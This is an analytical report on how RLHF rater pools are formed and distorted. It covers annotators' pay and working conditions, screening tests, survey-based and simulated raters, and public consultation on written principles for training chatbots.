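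Weighting doesn't improve the estimate for the group itself. If 12 of the 20 prefer answer A, the company's best guess is that 60 per cent of the group do, with a standard error of 11 points. The true figure could easily be from about 40 to 80 per cent, so the company can't be confident that most of the group prefers A. Multiplying 12 and 8 by 5 gives 60 and 40, which look like the answers of 100 people but contain no more information than the original 20. A reward model trained on the weighted data would also learn those 20 people's quirks five times as strongly.

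Recruiting 80 more members of the group would cut the standard error to about 5 points. The cost depends heavily on how the company finds them. If it hires more people from the same source, where the group is 2 per cent of the pool, it will need 5,000 raters in total to get 100 from the group. If it can find and remove the filter that keeps the group away, it may need to hire only the extra 80.

A subtler problem arises when the 20 differ from the rest of their group. Suppose that 40 per cent of the group own a computer and 60 per cent have only a phone. Among the computer owners, 70 per cent prefer A, but among the phone users only 40 per cent do. Across the whole group, A's support is

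0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52

If the rating tool works only on computers, the company will keep getting a figure close to 70 per cent. Giving the group more weight will increase that mistaken figure's influence, and recruiting thousands more members through the same tool will only make the company more confident in it. The company has no ratings from phone users to weight, but it could correct the error if it had ratings from even a modest number of them and knew how common they were.

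## How do pay and working conditions shape who stays and what they answer?

Opening annotation work to more people widens the rater pool only if the new raters stay and give their own opinions. Low and unpredictable pay makes both less likely. People are more likely to accept it if they have another income or no better option, and the risk of losing pay gives raters a reason to guess which answer the client wants. Surveys document these conditions fairly well in the United States and Kenya. There is much less evidence that they change preference data, and the main experiment on pay used photographs of doorways rather than preference judgments.

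### What a budget buys

A fixed budget buys more ratings where wages are lower. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that annotation work has followed cheap labour across borders, much as manufacturing did. American workers reported a median of $15 an hour in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in Kenya for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* and found that the most common pay was $200 to $300 a month. About half of them worked 40 to 60 hours a week, so a typical wage might be around $1.15 an hour. Three Americans with biomedical training earned $50 an hour for annotating medical text for *MedFabric* (2026).

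The table shows how many ratings $10,000 in wages would buy if each one took three minutes.

| | Hourly wage | Cost of one rating | Ratings for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan worker | $1.15 | 6 cents | about 173,000 |
| American generalist | $15 | 75 cents | about 13,000 |
| American with biomedical training | $50 | $2.50 | 4,000 |

A company that spent half its wage budget on Kenyan raters and half on American generalists would get 93 per cent of its ratings from Kenya. A company that used only American generalists could add one Kenyan rating for every American one and raise its wage bill by only about 8 per cent. Recruitment, management and the contractor's profit would cost extra, but wages are no reason to leave Kenyans out of a pool that already includes Americans.

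Demand for fluent English and professional credentials pulls other work towards richer countries, where pay varies widely. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally of advertisements by the job board AITraining.jobs, listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Rates for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ran from $24 at the lowest-paying platform to $300 at the highest-paying. However, an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work a person will get, and for many workers the number of hours is the bigger problem.

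### Three jobs that reports often merge

News stories about the people who train AI often group together rating chatbots' answers, labelling images and moderating social media. Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya’s slums, they’re doing our digital dirty work*, presents the trauma of Kenyan social media moderators as part of the cost of building AI. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed a man who labelled pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day, then started a second job writing the messages that lonely people received from AI sex bots. Moderators' decisions can end up as training data, but these disturbing accounts are weak evidence about the working day of someone who compares chatbots' answers to everyday requests.

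Wilson and colleagues' 134 respondents most often did labelling (120 people), followed by content moderation (67) and data cleaning (52). Only 33, about a quarter, checked user preferences, the job closest to RLHF. Many people did several of these jobs, and the pay figures cover all respondents. Such surveys are therefore better evidence about the labour market that RLHF raters work in than about the raters themselves.

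### Unpaid hours and cancelled projects

For the American survey, a union of Alphabet workers and the advocacy group TechEquity questioned 160 people and interviewed 15. Respondents typically had 29 hours of paid work a week, which comes to $22,620 a year at the median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone with 29 paid hours who waits another eight unpaid effectively earns $11.76 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

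The survey may overrepresent unhappy workers because the union campaigns for better conditions, and it includes people who rate search results as well as chatbots. But TIME reported on an earlier study that also found unpaid work. The 250 workers in that study, spread across five platforms, spent 26.8 per cent of their time on unpaid tasks such as looking for work and taking tests. Including that time, they earned an average of $2.15 an hour.

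Some people pass every test and then get no work. Workers at Mindrift, a platform that advertises for experts, told the Pulitzer Center that they could go weeks or months without tasks. Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, so they earned nothing in the meantime. One worker kept seeing the same few names getting tasks.

Better-paid projects can also end suddenly. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a writer who took a job through Mercor after losing her work to AI. She wrote questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. She enjoyed the work, thought the pay was good and was counting on the money to rent a flat, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled.

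Mercor sent Katya its next offer on a Sunday evening, and her induction call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract. This time she rated chatbot conversations, partly on whether the tone was appropriate, and she kept going until she had to sleep. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. Raters from those countries would presumably have judged the tone better, and working while tired probably made all of Katya's ratings less reliable.

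### Annotation work in Kenya

More than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama, an annotation company in Nairobi. During the layoffs, the WageIndicator Foundation and Kenya's Data Labelers Association surveyed workers about their pay. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from 57 responses. In the previous month, men had earned an average of about $200 from their main employer or platform, and women about $170. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned what WageIndicator estimates a self-employed worker needs to cover living and working costs. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

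With so few responses, the gap between men and women could easily be chance, and people who had just seen colleagues lose their jobs were bound to feel insecure. The reported level of pay is more believable because Wilson and colleagues found something similar in a larger sample, where women also earned less. Their respondents typically earned about half of Kenya's average pay, which they put at $540 a month. Sixty of the 134 respondents saw graphic material every day, and people who saw more of it were not paid more.

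Koebler describes a workforce that often earns a few dollars a day. The surveys suggest higher pay, about $9 a day if $200 is spread over 22 working days. But both surveys recruited through workers' organisations, so they may have missed people who pick up occasional tasks. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua, the association's president, describes people who worked a full month without pay and had nobody to report it to.

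Fairwork (2025), a research project at Oxford that scores employers, examined Sama in more detail. It interviewed 32 current and recent workers in Kenya and Uganda and reviewed the company's policies. Sama paid above the minimum wage and on time, but workers described unpaid overtime to meet targets and redo tasks, and "benching", in which they waited without wages for a possible new contract. Fear of being benched led them to work longer hours and keep quiet about problems.

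Sama responded by changing its policy to count compulsory meetings and rework as paid time. It also raised its minimum pay in Kenya to about $238 a month and promised not to consider complaints when deciding whether to renew contracts. Fairwork gave it three points out of ten, although a missing point means only that the evidence was insufficient. Sama hadn't allowed a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found its interviewees through unions, other contacts and a public call. People with complaints were probably overrepresented as a result.

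A salaried office job solves some of these problems. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 workers at Indian annotation firms, most of whom labelled images for the car industry. The workers had fixed salaries and benefits such as pensions and insurance, so they were paid even while waiting for tasks. But their contracts lasted only 12 to 18 months on average, and managers raised the daily target as soon as workers could meet it.

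### Who leaves and who can afford to stay

Nobody appears to have followed RLHF raters over time to see who leaves. Surveys mostly reach people who still do the work, so they provide only clues. Some of the Kenyans who lost their jobs planned to try other platforms, and others to leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves there. In Wilson and colleagues' survey, women had fewer years of experience than men, which could mean that they leave sooner or that they started later. About half of all respondents had done the work for four to six years, so it isn't always short-term.

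Better-paid annotation work attracts a different group. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), it includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who annotate in their off-hours. Workers with another salary can easily wait when no tasks are available, while those with no other prospects may have to put up with the gaps. The workers most likely to leave are probably those who need a steady income and can find it elsewhere, such as a parent offered a job in a shop.

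Uneven turnover could quickly undo careful recruitment. Suppose a pool starts out evenly split between people with another income and people who need steady pay, and that 5 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second leave each month. After a year, people with another income make up 79 per cent of those who remain. A company that balances its pool at the start therefore needs to recheck the balance later, weighting each person by how many ratings they supplied.

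Many people stay because the work suits them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that workers value its flexibility and accessibility. Work that can be done at home at midnight may be the only kind open to a carer. Edwin Mwaura, who has done annotation work in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that technology companies "are providing us with work", and wants them to find out what the conditions are like.

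*Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025), an AFP report on workers' complaints, includes a response from Scale AI. The company said that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, and that it warns workers about disturbing topics and lets them stop a task whenever they like. That may be true, but workers can still earn less than a minimum-wage income if they spend half the week waiting without pay. Guaranteeing some paid hours would reduce that risk without forcing everyone into an office.

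### Guessing what the client wants

If a client can reject work without paying for it, an honest answer can cost the rater money. Suppose a rating pays 50 cents, and the rater prefers answer B but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the client prefers A. If the client pays only for ratings it agrees with, the rater can expect to earn an average of 15 cents by honestly choosing B and 35 cents by choosing A.

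Munir and colleagues call this "performative alignment" and argue that workers in poorer countries end up giving quick, generic answers instead of drawing on what they know about their own cultures. Their review shows that the problem is recognised, but not how often it happens in RLHF.

Even moderate guessing could distort the preference data. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, but half of B's supporters choose A because they think the client wants it. The recorded split becomes 80 to 20. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's score lead over B grows from 0.41 to 1.39, and training can exaggerate it further. Recruiting more people who prefer B helps much less if half of them also hide their preference. The company's records would still show a diverse pool, and consistency checks could miss the problem.

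Time pressure can have a similar effect. If a comparison pays 50 cents, a rater who finishes in two minutes earns $15 an hour, while one who spends six minutes checking the facts earns $5. The faster rater has to rely on whatever is visible at a glance, such as length or a confident tone. In the American survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated time thought it was often too short for accurate work. In addition, 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks without adequate training.

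Raters who can't ask questions have to guess. Smart and colleagues note that workers rarely get to challenge the labels they have to apply. The Sama workers who kept quiet for fear of losing their contracts would probably also hesitate to tell a manager that an instruction made no sense in Kenya.

### How a screening test can remove dissent

A company can also lose unusual opinions before the paid work begins. Suppose it tests applicants on 20 comparisons and accepts those who match its own reference labels on at least 16. If an applicant agrees with each label with probability p, the chance of passing is the sum, for k from 16 to 20, of

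C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers match. Applicants who agree with the labels 90 per cent of the time pass about 96 per cent of the time. Those who agree 70 per cent of the time pass only about 24 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens to 1,000 applicants of each kind, including after a second test of the same difficulty.

| | Agree 90% of the time | Agree 70% of the time | Split |
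|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50/50 |
| Pass the first test | 957 | 238 | 80/20 |
| Pass both tests | 916 | 56 | 94/6 |

A screening test can exclude a group without anyone at the company intending it. If religious applicants agree with a secular researcher's labels only 70 per cent of the time, the test will remove most of them, even if it has no questions about religion. Those who pass may have learned what the researcher likes, and will know what to choose in the paid work.

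There seems to be no reliable figure for how common such tests are in RLHF. OpenAI used agreement with its researchers to help select InstructGPT's raters, while Anthropic said in 2022 that it didn't filter on agreement. More recent practice is harder to see because a contractor could be running tests that the developer never describes. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement about Claude 3 that outside data work platforms engage and manage its data workers.

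Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Annotates in NLP?* that papers on language technology often leave out annotators' pay. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers included some information on recruitment for about 90 per cent of the tasks, but included any on training for only 19 per cent and released guidelines for 34 per cent. Researchers may have trained annotators and paid them well without reporting it.

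### Catching careless work without punishing disagreement

Companies need to check for carelessness, because a rater who clicks at random adds noise and one who asks a chatbot for the answer adds the chatbot's opinion. Without checks, a company that pays a wide pool of people could still end up with the opinions of one model. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI to Train* (2026) reports that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools.

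But a test can catch careless applicants without contested questions. Suppose all 20 questions have a clear answer, such as which of two replies is in the language the user asked for, and both kinds of applicant get 95 per cent of them right. Then 99.7 per cent of each group will score at least 16 out of 20, compared with 0.6 per cent of people who answer by flipping a coin. Coin-flippers would do just as badly on contested questions, so including those questions removes people who disagree without catching more people who click at random.

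*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from examples on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. This is sensible if the earlier raters were varied, but if they all had similar backgrounds, what seemed obvious to them may not be obvious to everyone. Even fair test questions couldn't have let in anyone excluded by the study's other rules, which admitted only people in the US or UK who had attended college, spoke English as their first language and had an approval rating of at least 95 per cent.

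Other checks don't depend on agreement. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) required raters to spend at least 30 seconds on each item. A minimum time discourages rushing, though a bored rater can just wait. A company can also repeat some questions, or ask for a short explanation of a surprising choice. Munir and colleagues describe methods that use such explanations to distinguish real agreement from low effort. But explanations take time, favour people who write easily and are easy to produce with AI, so demanding one for every rating would be a mistake.

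The simplest safeguard may be for a company to pay for every completed rating. It can investigate suspicious patterns afterwards and let raters respond before removing them. The company will sometimes pay for careless work, but raters will no longer lose pay for an honest minority opinion.

### Does higher pay buy better ratings?

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested both pay and instructions. They asked 307 people to judge whether the building entrance in each of 100 photographs was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Some participants received detailed rules, some incomplete rules, and some only the general standard that a wheelchair user had to be able to get in without help. Everyone received a base payment of £4.50, and about half could earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly selected answers were correct.

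| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |
| Bonus | 80.1% |

The bonus raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while detailed rules raised it by nearly 11. Participants with the bonus also took 27 per cent longer over each image. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people with detailed rules, who reached 86.7 per cent accuracy, so money seems to help more when people know how to use the extra effort.

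The experiment provides limited evidence about wages because participants could earn the bonus only by matching the answer key. It didn't test what happens when a company pays everyone more. The target of eight out of ten was also quite easy. Someone as accurate as the group without a bonus (78 per cent) would have had about a 62 per cent chance of reaching it, which gave many participants little reason to try harder.

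The answer key also gave an advantage to participants who saw the detailed rules, because one of the researchers had used those rules to write it. For example, the rules required every ramp to have a handrail. Participants who saw only the general standard weren't shown this requirement, so they might be marked wrong for thinking a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without one. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore came from telling people what was in the key. That is fine when a building code defines the right answer, but a company that paid a similar bonus for judging how a chatbot should talk about divorce would be paying raters to agree with its opinion.

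As of December 2026, there appears to be no comparable experiment on preference data. Munir and colleagues cite research in which volunteers were often more accurate than paid workers on subjects they knew and cared about. So pay isn't the only way to get careful work, but a pool of volunteers would leave out people who can't afford to work for free.

Higher pay might broaden a pool of raters more than it improves their accuracy. A better rate could attract people who have other ways to earn a living and would never rate chatbots for $2 an hour. It would also attract experienced crowdworkers, who know where to look and can claim tasks within minutes. If places go to whoever applies first, a company could double its rates and end up with much the same people. To broaden the pool, it would have to reserve places for the groups it lacks.

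Steadier pay may matter as much as higher pay. A job that pays $300 in half of all weeks and nothing in the rest has the same average as one that pays $150 every week, but only the second lets someone without savings plan for rent. A company could test this by offering the same rating work with and without guaranteed hours, then comparing who applies, who stays at least three months and how they answer.

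## Can surveys, AI raters or public consultation stand in for people who cannot be hired?

Better pay and guaranteed hours won't bring everyone into the rater pool, because some people have only a phone, can't read English or don't want the job. A company that wants their preferences could use answers they have already given to a survey, or use a model to predict what they would choose. It could also replace many of its raters with a model that follows written principles, and consult the public about what those principles should be. Surveys and consultations can add opinions that a company's raters don't hold, while a model working alone mostly repeats what it has already learned.

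### Turning survey answers into preference data

Agarwal and colleagues built their dataset, PLURAL, from the Integrated Values Survey, in which 156,658 people in 92 countries answered questions such as whether bribery is ever justifiable and whether men have more right to a job than women. Fixed-choice answers can't train a chatbot directly, so the researchers used language models to convert them into preference data.

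They kept 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, choosing those about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often people attend religious services. Then they picked 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, in proportion to the country's mix of sex, age and education.

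The models generated the data in two stages. First, a model received one respondent's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions. It wrote five situations in which that person might ask a chatbot for advice, each with one short answer that fitted the respondent's values and one that went against them. Then a model expanded both answers into full replies without changing the position either took. Five comparisons per respondent for each of the 41 question groups would make 410,000 across 2,000 respondents, but the paper reports about 500,000.

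In one PLURAL example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and the preferred answer advises against it. The survey respondent whose views this answer is meant to reflect never saw the question. Someone who generally disapproves of unofficial strikes might still support one at a dangerous factory, or might want the chatbot to set out both sides. PLURAL leaves little room for either, because the researchers told the models to take sides. The researchers checked 50 comparisons by hand and found that 98 per cent were faithful to the respondent's survey answers. This is good evidence that the models reflected the survey answers accurately, but not that respondents would have picked the "preferred" replies.

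### What a chatbot learned from the survey

The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. Each copy answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine traits, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. The researchers then compared each copy's average scores with its country's profile in GLOBE, an older study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies.

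Ordinary Llama was an average of 1.30 points away from India's profile. Training on PLURAL cut this error by 27.7 per cent, to 0.94, the largest improvement among the five countries. Japan's was the smallest, at 15.7 per cent. When the researchers repeated the test for Brazil with two Qwen models, the error fell by only 6 to 7 per cent.

These figures are weaker evidence of national differences than they seem. The five countries' profiles were 0.49 points apart on average, but the five trained models were only 0.09 points apart, about 18 per cent as much. If the model trained for Japan was 0.09 points from the one trained for India, it was at most 1.03 points (0.94 + 0.09) from India's profile. It would then have cut Llama's error for India by at least 21 per cent without any Indian data. Much of the improvement may therefore come from something the national datasets have in common.

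The survey answers did help. With about 5,000 comparisons for India, PLURAL cut the error by 18.1 per cent, while comparisons that the same models wrote about invented characters with some connection to India cut it by only 7.0 per cent. The target is also questionable, since GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, who aren't a cross-section of any country, and were published in 2004.

People also found the trained models' answers more typical of their countries. In blind comparisons with ordinary Llama, the estimated chance that an evaluator would pick the PLURAL model's answer was 72 per cent in India, 71 in Japan and 58 in Brazil. The lead in Brazil wasn't statistically significant. Against a model trained on the Community Alignment dataset from Zhang and colleagues, that chance was 62 per cent in India and 52 in Brazil. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models'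 scores differed most, so the leads would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

The 176 evaluators also said which answer fitted their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues analysed only the evaluators' judgements of what was typical. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The typical Japanese answer would not have reflected this person's values. Judgements of what is typical can help in choosing a chatbot's default answer, but that default can still be wrong for many users.

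The researchers kept all of PLURAL's text in English so that differences in language wouldn't obscure differences in values. But many Indians and Brazilians will write to a chatbot in Hindi or Portuguese, and the chatbot's values may shift when they do. The models also made some odd mistakes, such as placing a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

The dataset reproduces harmful values along with harmless ones. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable, PLURAL contains arguments for bribery.

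### Asking a model to play the rater

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details and what the person had written about their values and how AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

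The researchers compared GPT-4o's rankings with the person's using Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs, and

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings average 0. The table also shows how well people's rankings matched their own scores for the same conversations.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order (approximate) | Same favourite |
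|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, shown the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| The person's own scores | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

GPT-4o did much better at predicting the overall ranking. When it held its own conversations, it put the four models in the same order as people did. When it saw the real conversations, it swapped only the top two models, which people had rated almost equally. A company choosing between a few finished chatbots might save money by using simulated raters, although a test of four models is small.

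Many errors in individual rankings cancel out, so the overall order of the models can be right even when those rankings are poor. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45 per cent of the time and the one in the last position best only 7 per cent of the time. People ranked those positions best 24 and 29 per cent of the time. The researchers shuffled the positions, so this bias affected all four models about equally. It still distorted many individual rankings, which matters for training because a reward model learns from individual comparisons.

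The personal details may have added very little. The most popular model won about 32 per cent of people's first choices, so a program that always named that model might have matched GPT-4o's 32 per cent in the harder version. This comparison is rough because people made those first choices after a single reply rather than a whole conversation.

Simulated people were also less varied than real ones, most of all when the subject was emotional wellbeing. They often discussed universal basic income and remote work, while only the real participants raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training, which makes models avoid starting politically sensitive conversations. GPT-4o's characters also flattered the chatbots much more than people did and repeated details from their profiles word for word. A company that added thousands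 of simulated people to its pool would get more ratings but might get few new opinions.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared, and the researchers describe their method as simple. Newer simulators train on records of how people behave and may well do better. But GPT-4o had profiles that real participants had written. A company that has never heard from farmers in rural Madagascar has no such profiles, so it would be using the model to simulate the people it knows least about. It would also need real ratings from some of those farmers to check whether the simulated ratings were accurate.

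### Replacing ratings with written principles

AI feedback usually isn't designed to imitate particular people. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the constitution is a list of written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and a model uses one of them to compare two answers. The reward model learns from the AI's choices as it would from a human rater's, and the rest of the training is unchanged.

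AI raters save a lot of human work. Suppose a company uses 50 principles equally often to produce 100,000 comparisons. Each principle decides 2,000 of them, and the company can redo those by changing a sentence and running the model again. No one has to read harmful answers all day for low pay. But the people who lose the rating work also lose whatever influence it gave them, and anyone who can edit the principles gains a great deal of influence.

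The people who decide how a model should behave mostly work for its developer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several things they consider. InstructGPT had about 40 raters, so the number of people directly involved may not have changed much, but OpenAI's employees are even less representative of the world's population than those raters were.

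The people who write the principles for AI feedback don't fully control how they are applied, because a model has to interpret them. People disagree about what counts as "respectful", and how a model applies the word depends on its training text and earlier human ratings. A narrow pool of raters can therefore keep influencing a chatbot after AI feedback has replaced them. The wording also doesn't settle which principle takes priority when they conflict, for instance when the honest answer isn't the kindest.

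One big advantage of written principles over ratings is that outsiders can read the principles and object to them. A religious user who dislikes a principle can point to the sentence, which nobody can do with 100,000 unexplained choices between two responses.

AI feedback hasn't replaced human raters everywhere. In 2023, when Anthropic tested a constitution written by the public, it still used human ratings to teach helpfulness and applied the constitution's principles only to harmlessness. Job boards were advertising thousands of roles for people to train AI in December 2026, so companies were still paying for plenty of human judgment. The Model Spec is little help in estimating the balance between human and AI feedback, because OpenAI deliberately leaves training details out of it.

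### Letting the public write the principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest example of public consultation changing a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults through the survey company PureSpectrum. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but PureSpectrum's tools didn't allow matching on race. The researchers also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so this rule may have excluded a large minority of the public.

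Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements.

They selected statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, without using their demographics. A statement's score is then

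share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72, just short of the effective cutoff of 0.723. If 95 per cent of group A's 800 members and half of group B's 200 members agree with a statement, it has 86 per cent support overall but scores only 0.475 and fails.

The measure lets a small group block principles, which ordinary pooling doesn't, but the group can't get its own principles adopted, because a statement it strongly supports still fails if the other group is split on it. The measure also favours uncontroversial statements. Most people can agree that a chatbot should be honest, but principles on abortion would rarely pass, so the developer or the model would still have to decide how to discuss it.

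The researchers set the cutoff so that the public constitution had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities, and it more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

### Did the public's principles change the model?

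Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human ratings for helpfulness, so their comparison is better controlled than any of the experiments on different raters. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful.

The public's model was less biased on all nine kinds of social bias tested, such as bias about disability. The test uses questions that can't be answered from the information provided and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. People judged Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, a margin equivalent to winning about 53 out of 100 comparisons.

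Some of the differences between the models in the experiment may not reflect what the public wanted. The researchers had merged similar statements in the public constitution, while Anthropic's constitution repeated some ideas and used the word "harmless" six times. That repetition could explain the difference in harmlessness. With only one model per constitution, some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

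On political questions, the public's model matched American opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well than Anthropic's did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. The Americans who wrote those principles apparently didn't want a chatbot that shared their politics, which conflicts with PLURAL's assumption that people want advice based on their own values. People may want impartiality on politics and more personal advice about their families, but a company can't learn from a survey of values which topics people want handled in each way.

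### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ.

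OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and the largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But GPT-5 Thinking had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's almost as often without the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help to show how much of the agreement came from the rules.

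A researcher and an automated system each turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary of the announcement by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, one adopted change clarified that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic or politician, provided it isn't manipulative. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed.

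These decisions may have been sensible. Participants compared answers to one prompt at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if millions of people used a chatbot for political persuasion. But OpenAI treated the public's views as evidence and kept the authority for itself. It also didn't ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used the same study to find out why people preferred the answers they did. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. One way of scoring an answer adds up the criteria it meets, each weighted by

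average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

A criterion that one person wrote and rated 8 scores 8, while one that 16 people rated 5 on average scores 10, which is 5 times the fourth root of 16. A single participant with an unusual concern can therefore have a lot of influence on this score. However, participants could not see the criteria others had added, so they could not support a good point someone else had raised, as they could on Polis.

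A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request for relevant Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but the short list omits both. The shorter version is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

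In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's overall ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. They worked about as well for 297 newcomers from 31 countries as for people from the original study, which suggests that the criteria weren't just personal quirks. OpenAI used the criteria to measure how well its existing models matched the participants' wishes, a more modest use than training a new model on them.

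### Reaching people who aren't online

These consultations missed many of the same people that annotation work misses. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and Anthropic's had to know something about AI already. An online consultation can include people who don't want a rating job, but it excludes people without internet access.

However, public consultation takes much less of people's time than rating answers. At 15 seconds each, the 38,252 votes on Polis would have taken about 160 hours. Rating 100,000 pairs of answers at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. A company could therefore use slower and more expensive ways to consult people, such as sending interviewers to their homes, as the values survey does.

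The interviewers could read out a few dozen pairs of chatbot answers in the local language, so participants wouldn't need a computer, an account or any English. They could also ask whether people want a chatbot to share their values or stay neutral, and on which subjects. The company would get far too few ratings to train a chatbot on them alone, but enough to check whether PLURAL's "preferred" answers, a simulated rater's choices or the company's principles match what people want.
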